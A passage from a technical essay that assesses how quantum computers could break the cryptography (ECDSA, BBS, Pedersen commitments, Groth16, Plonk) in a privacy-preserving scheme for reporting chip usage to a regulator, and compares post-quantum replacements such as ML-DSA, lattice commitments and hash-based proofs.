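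In BBS, a quantum computer could derive a chip's private key $x$ from its public key $W = xP_2$ and sign false readings. The proofs would still hide the readings, because the operator randomises the signature before showing it, and a signature on any other reading could have produced the same points. However, a quantum computer could find the chip's secret $f$ from a monthly tag used with anonymous attestation, $T = f \cdot P_{\text{period}}$, and compute the chip's tags for every other month. Tags made by hashing a secret avoid this problem.

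A quantum computer would need to compute only one discrete logarithm to recover Plonk's setup secret $\tau$ from the published point $\tau G$. It wouldn't matter how many people had taken part in the setup ceremony or how carefully they had destroyed their contributions. Groth16 has five secrets, each of which could be recovered from points in its parameters. An attacker who had recovered either system's secrets could forge proofs with ordinary arithmetic. Old proofs would still keep the readings private, since their zero-knowledge property doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

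| Component | Could someone forge or reopen it? | Could someone read the hidden data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitment | Yes | No |
| ElGamal commitment | No | Yes |
| Bulletproof | Yes | No |
| BBS signature and proof | Yes | No, but monthly tags become linkable |
| Groth16 or Plonk proof | Yes | No |
| Salted hash | No known attack | No known attack |
| Ligero or STARK proof | No known attack | No known attack |

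The table assumes that nobody recorded the readings on their way from the chips to the operator's software. If the readings crossed a network under elliptic-curve encryption, an eavesdropper could store the traffic and decrypt it later with a quantum computer.

### Dated records as evidence

Suppose a regulator accepts a Bulletproof in 2027 and a quantum computer able to forge one appears in 2035. The proof is still good evidence, because nobody could have forged it in 2027. But from 2035 anyone with such a machine could make a false proof that looked the same, so the regulator has to show that its copy dates from before then.

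The regulator can date the month's records by hashing the signed reports, commitments, proof, parameters and registry together and publishing the digest somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the archives of several states. A timestamping service that signs with ECDSA wouldn't be enough, because a quantum attacker could forge a signature on a false date. If the hash function began to look weak, the regulator would hash the archive again with a newer one and publish that digest before the old function failed.

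Dating a record doesn't protect proofs or openings that the operator produces later. An operator with a quantum computer could open old commitments to false readings if the regulator picks them for a spot check, or discovers a stolen key and asks for a new proof of an old month. To prevent this, the operator could include a digest of the full list of readings and blinding factors in the original dated record. It knew only one opening of each commitment at that time, so a list with any other values would fail to open them. For the example fleet, the list takes up about 560 kilobytes if the chips use P-384.

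Dated evidence is also no longer convincing if someone secretly had a working quantum computer before the record was made. The public may not know when this risk begins. For example, Babbush and colleagues withheld their attack circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof of what the circuits could do, because they thought the details had become too dangerous to release.

### A hash-based proof of a breakable signature

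eid-privacy's *Longfellow* describes Frigo and shelat's system as post-quantum safe. That is true of the proof, which relies on hashing, but the ECDSA signature inside it is still breakable. An operator with a quantum computer could derive a chip's private key from its public key, sign a low reading and make a perfectly sound proof that the signature is valid. The regulator would then have a true proof about a false reading.

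Publishing only hashes of the public keys, as many Bitcoin addresses do, wouldn't help. Hashing protects a coin from people who have never seen its public key, but the operator has the chip and can read the key from its certificate.

The operator would need one quantum computation to break each key. In the earlier example of extracted keys, hiding the excess required 772 keys. At an hour per key, one machine would take about a month to break them. A manufacturer's certificate key is a more efficient target, because breaking that one key would let the operator certify any number of nonexistent chips, unless the regulator had already fixed the list of accepted keys.

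### Estimates for 256-bit and 384-bit curves

Researchers measure the resources these attacks need in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory protected by error correction, usually built from many physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a three-qubit logic operation, and the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the attack takes. Most estimates are for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses.

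| Estimate (2026) | Curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | secp256k1 | 1,200 or 1,450 | 90 million or 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, June | Any 256-bit prime field | about 1,210 or 1,460 | about 106 million or 84 million |
| Luo and colleagues, July | secp256k1 | 835 | about 2 billion |
| Luo and colleagues' method, scaled up | 384-bit | 1,219 | about 6.7 billion |
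| Häner and colleagues, September | secp256k1 | 1,457 | 39.3 million |
| Guang and colleagues, November | secp256k1 | 1,246 | 102 runs of 11.9 million |

Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could compute an elliptic curve discrete logarithm in 18 to 23 minutes. It could do half the work before the public key is known, leaving about 9 to 12 minutes of work afterward. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, then published circuits that need similar resources, including a version that would work on the P-256 curve.

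The 384-bit row applies the formula in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) to the size of curve that NVIDIA's networking parts use. Breaking a curve of this size needs 46 per cent more logical qubits and 3.4 times as many gates. If Babbush and colleagues' running times grew in proportion to the gate count, breaking a P-384 key would take a little over an hour. A longer curve would therefore only delay an attack, perhaps until a somewhat bigger machine exists.

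*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack into many short runs, because a quantum computer has to control its errors throughout each run. The largest run, measured by qubits multiplied by gates, is 3.87 times smaller than the one Häner and colleagues designed, but the total work is 8.79 times greater. Part of the reduction in run size comes from symmetries of secp256k1 that P-256 and P-384 lack.

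The computing resources needed for the attack are still falling quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to improve the elliptic-curve addition at the centre of the attack. According to Guang and colleagues, the leading entry in November used 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 Toffoli gates per addition. Babbush and colleagues' faster circuit used about 2.1 million Toffoli gates, though the two counts follow different conventions.

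Other hardware would be smaller but slower. The design by Häner and colleagues would take 26 days on 20,000 trapped-ion qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) explores breaking 256-bit curves on neutral-atom machines with about 10,000 to 26,000 physical qubits. Existing neutral-atom arrays have held over 6,000 atoms, but fault-tolerant processing has reached only about 500 qubits.

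Breaking the signing keys of 772 chips to forge their readings would take 55 years at 26 days per key. Finding $t$ for the Pedersen commitments, or the setup secret for Plonk, would take 26 days and only has to be done once. The shared parameters are therefore likely to become unsafe well before a fleet's individual signing keys do.

### Post-quantum keys in security chips

The US standards agency NIST has published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on lattice problems, which involve finding short solutions to systems of equations, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. NIST also approves LMS and XMSS, two hash-based schemes in which the signer must track which keys it has used. A third new standard, FN-DSA, was not final at the end of September 2026, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

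The attestation protocol supports the new signatures. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, released in May 2025, is the first with post-quantum authentication and key exchange, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. NVIDIA's documents for its networking devices describe the earlier version 1.1.

Chip designers can also obtain suitable hardware. Caliptra, the open-source security block mentioned earlier, has included an ML-DSA circuit since version 2.0, according to the hardware specification from its maintainer, CHIPS Alliance. Version 2.1 offers ML-DSA with side-channel countermeasures. Menting (2025), in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, dates that release to October 2025 and identifies the signature as ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. Microsoft says it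 founded Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's GPUs may not contain the new block, despite the company's involvement. It isn't clear whether any accelerator on sale signs its attestation reports with a post-quantum key. NVIDIA's cuPQC library runs post-quantum algorithms on GPUs, but it is software for customers' applications. StorageNewsletter quotes Intel as calling post-quantum resilience a goal for its platforms "in the coming years".

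Government deadlines may force a change of cryptography. Doroz (2025), in *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, presented a NIST timetable that disallows ECDSA from 2035, including on P-256 and P-384. The EU's roadmap asks member states to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many other systems as feasible by 2035. An accelerator sold in 2027 might be retired before the 2035 deadlines, but disputes about its readings could outlast them.

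### Lattice commitments

A lattice commitment can replace a Pedersen commitment in the running sum. The chip picks a list $\mathbf r$ of very small random numbers and computes

$$\mathbf c_1 = A_1\mathbf r, \qquad c_2 = \mathbf a_2 \cdot \mathbf r + v \pmod q,$$

where $A_1$ and $\mathbf a_2$ contain public random numbers. Two different openings would give a short, nonzero list $\mathbf z$ with $A_1\mathbf z = 0$. Finding one is the short integer solution problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently even with a quantum computer. Hiding relies on a related problem, learning with errors. Song, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication*, use both problems to let a group member authenticate anonymously a limited number of times. With a limit of one report per period, such a scheme could do the job of the monthly tags.

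Adding commitments also adds their lists of small numbers. If each entry is $-1$, 0 or 1, an entry in the sum of 10,000 lists will typically have a magnitude of around 80 and could in theory reach 10,000. The designer must choose a larger $q$ and longer lists to keep the sum binding, which makes every commitment bigger. As a rough illustration, a commitment made of 1,280 32-bit numbers would take about 5 kilobytes per chip, or 51 megabytes for the example fleet, compared with 480 kilobytes for the fleet's Pedersen commitments on P-384. Lattice range proofs generally take kilobytes or tens of kilobytes, while a Bulletproof for the slack takes 672 bytes. The fleet needs only one range proof, so the commitments add much more to the total size.

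### Verifying ML-DSA in a circuit

ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature with tables of numbers in place of curve points. The private key consists of two lists of small numbers, $\mathbf s_1$ and $\mathbf s_2$, and the public key contains $\mathbf t = A\mathbf s_1 + \mathbf s_2$. To sign, the chip picks a random short $\mathbf y$, hashes the leading digits of $A\mathbf y$ with the message to get a challenge $c$, and answers with $\mathbf z = \mathbf y + c\,\mathbf s_1$. The verifier computes

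$$A\mathbf z - c\,\mathbf t = A\mathbf y - c\,\mathbf s_2.$$

The last term is so small that it changes few of the leading digits, and a short hint in the signature corrects those. The verifier then hashes the result and checks whether the hash equals $c$.

For ML-DSA-87, the circuit has to range-check about 3,800 numbers, which is manageable. Hashing takes more work. A short message needs about 12 runs of the Keccak function, and generating the table $A$ from the seed in the public key needs about 280 more. Each run has 38,400 AND operations, about one and a half times as much work as a SHA-256 block. At Frigo and shelat's speed of 4 milliseconds per block, the proof for the example's 20,000 signatures would take roughly half an hour on one thread if the regulator generated the tables outside the circuit. A design that hid the chips' public keys would have to generate the tables inside the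 circuit, which would raise the time to about ten hours. These figures are estimated from the standard's parameters rather than measured, but even ten hours is acceptable for a monthly report.

If the hash of each reading is signed, the regulator can check the ML-DSA signatures outside the proof. Doroz reports that a GPU can verify 3.5 million ML-DSA-87 signatures per second in large batches, so the 10,000 produced each month would take milliseconds. Each signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384, but the monthly total is only 46 megabytes.

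| Design for the example fleet | Data each month | Operator's time, one thread | Resists known quantum attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, Pedersen commitments and one Bulletproof | 1.4 MB | 0.04 seconds | No |
| ML-DSA, signed hashes and a hash-based proof | about 170 MB | about 3 minutes | Yes |
| ML-DSA and lattice commitments | about 100 MB | Not estimated | Yes |
| ML-DSA verified in a hash-based proof | Not estimated | half an hour to 10 hours | Yes |

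The option in the second row is the most practical replacement because all its parts exist and it needs no new kind of commitment. The operator's data grows more than a hundredfold, but the amount is still trivial for a data centre.

A chip that signs once a month could also use LMS. With a key that can sign 1,024 times, each signature would take about 2.5 kilobytes. But LMS is unsafe if the chip signs two messages with the same one-time key, and an operator who could restore the chip's memory to an earlier state could cause this. SLH-DSA doesn't have this weakness, but its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes.

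### Fixed or replaceable signatures

Supporters of putting ML-DSA in silicon now can point out that a chip's owner can't add dedicated signing hardware later, and that signing in firmware would leave the private key less protected, as it would with BBS. Firmware updates also need protection. Babbush and colleagues list firmware updates and secure boot among the uses of elliptic-curve signatures, which a quantum attacker could forge to install a counter that under-reports usage. If a chip relies on ECDSA to approve its post-quantum upgrade, it may not be possible to upgrade it safely if the upgrade comes too late.

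The argument for replaceable designs is that new schemes have often failed. HAWK, another lattice signature, was in the third round of a NIST competition when its designers withdrew it in July 2026. A published attack had roughly halved the block size needed to recover an equivalent key, and the work required grows exponentially with the block size. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* cites this to argue that even candidates that survive two rounds need a replacement plan. Attacks using ordinary computers had already broken two earlier candidates, Rainbow and SIKE. ML-DSA has had more scrutiny than HAWK, but a manufacturer that built in only ML-DSA would have no remedy if it failed.

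The two sides disagree more about the chip's signing key than about the whole chip. The part that approves firmware can use a fixed hash-based signature, which depends on the fewest assumptions and rarely needs to run. The chip can then sign readings with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, so that a forger has to break both, and still accept a third algorithm later. The ECDSA signature adds only 96 bytes per reading. SPDM lets the two communicating devices negotiate which algorithm to use, so the regulator would have to require both signatures. Otherwise, an operator could choose the one it had learned to forge.
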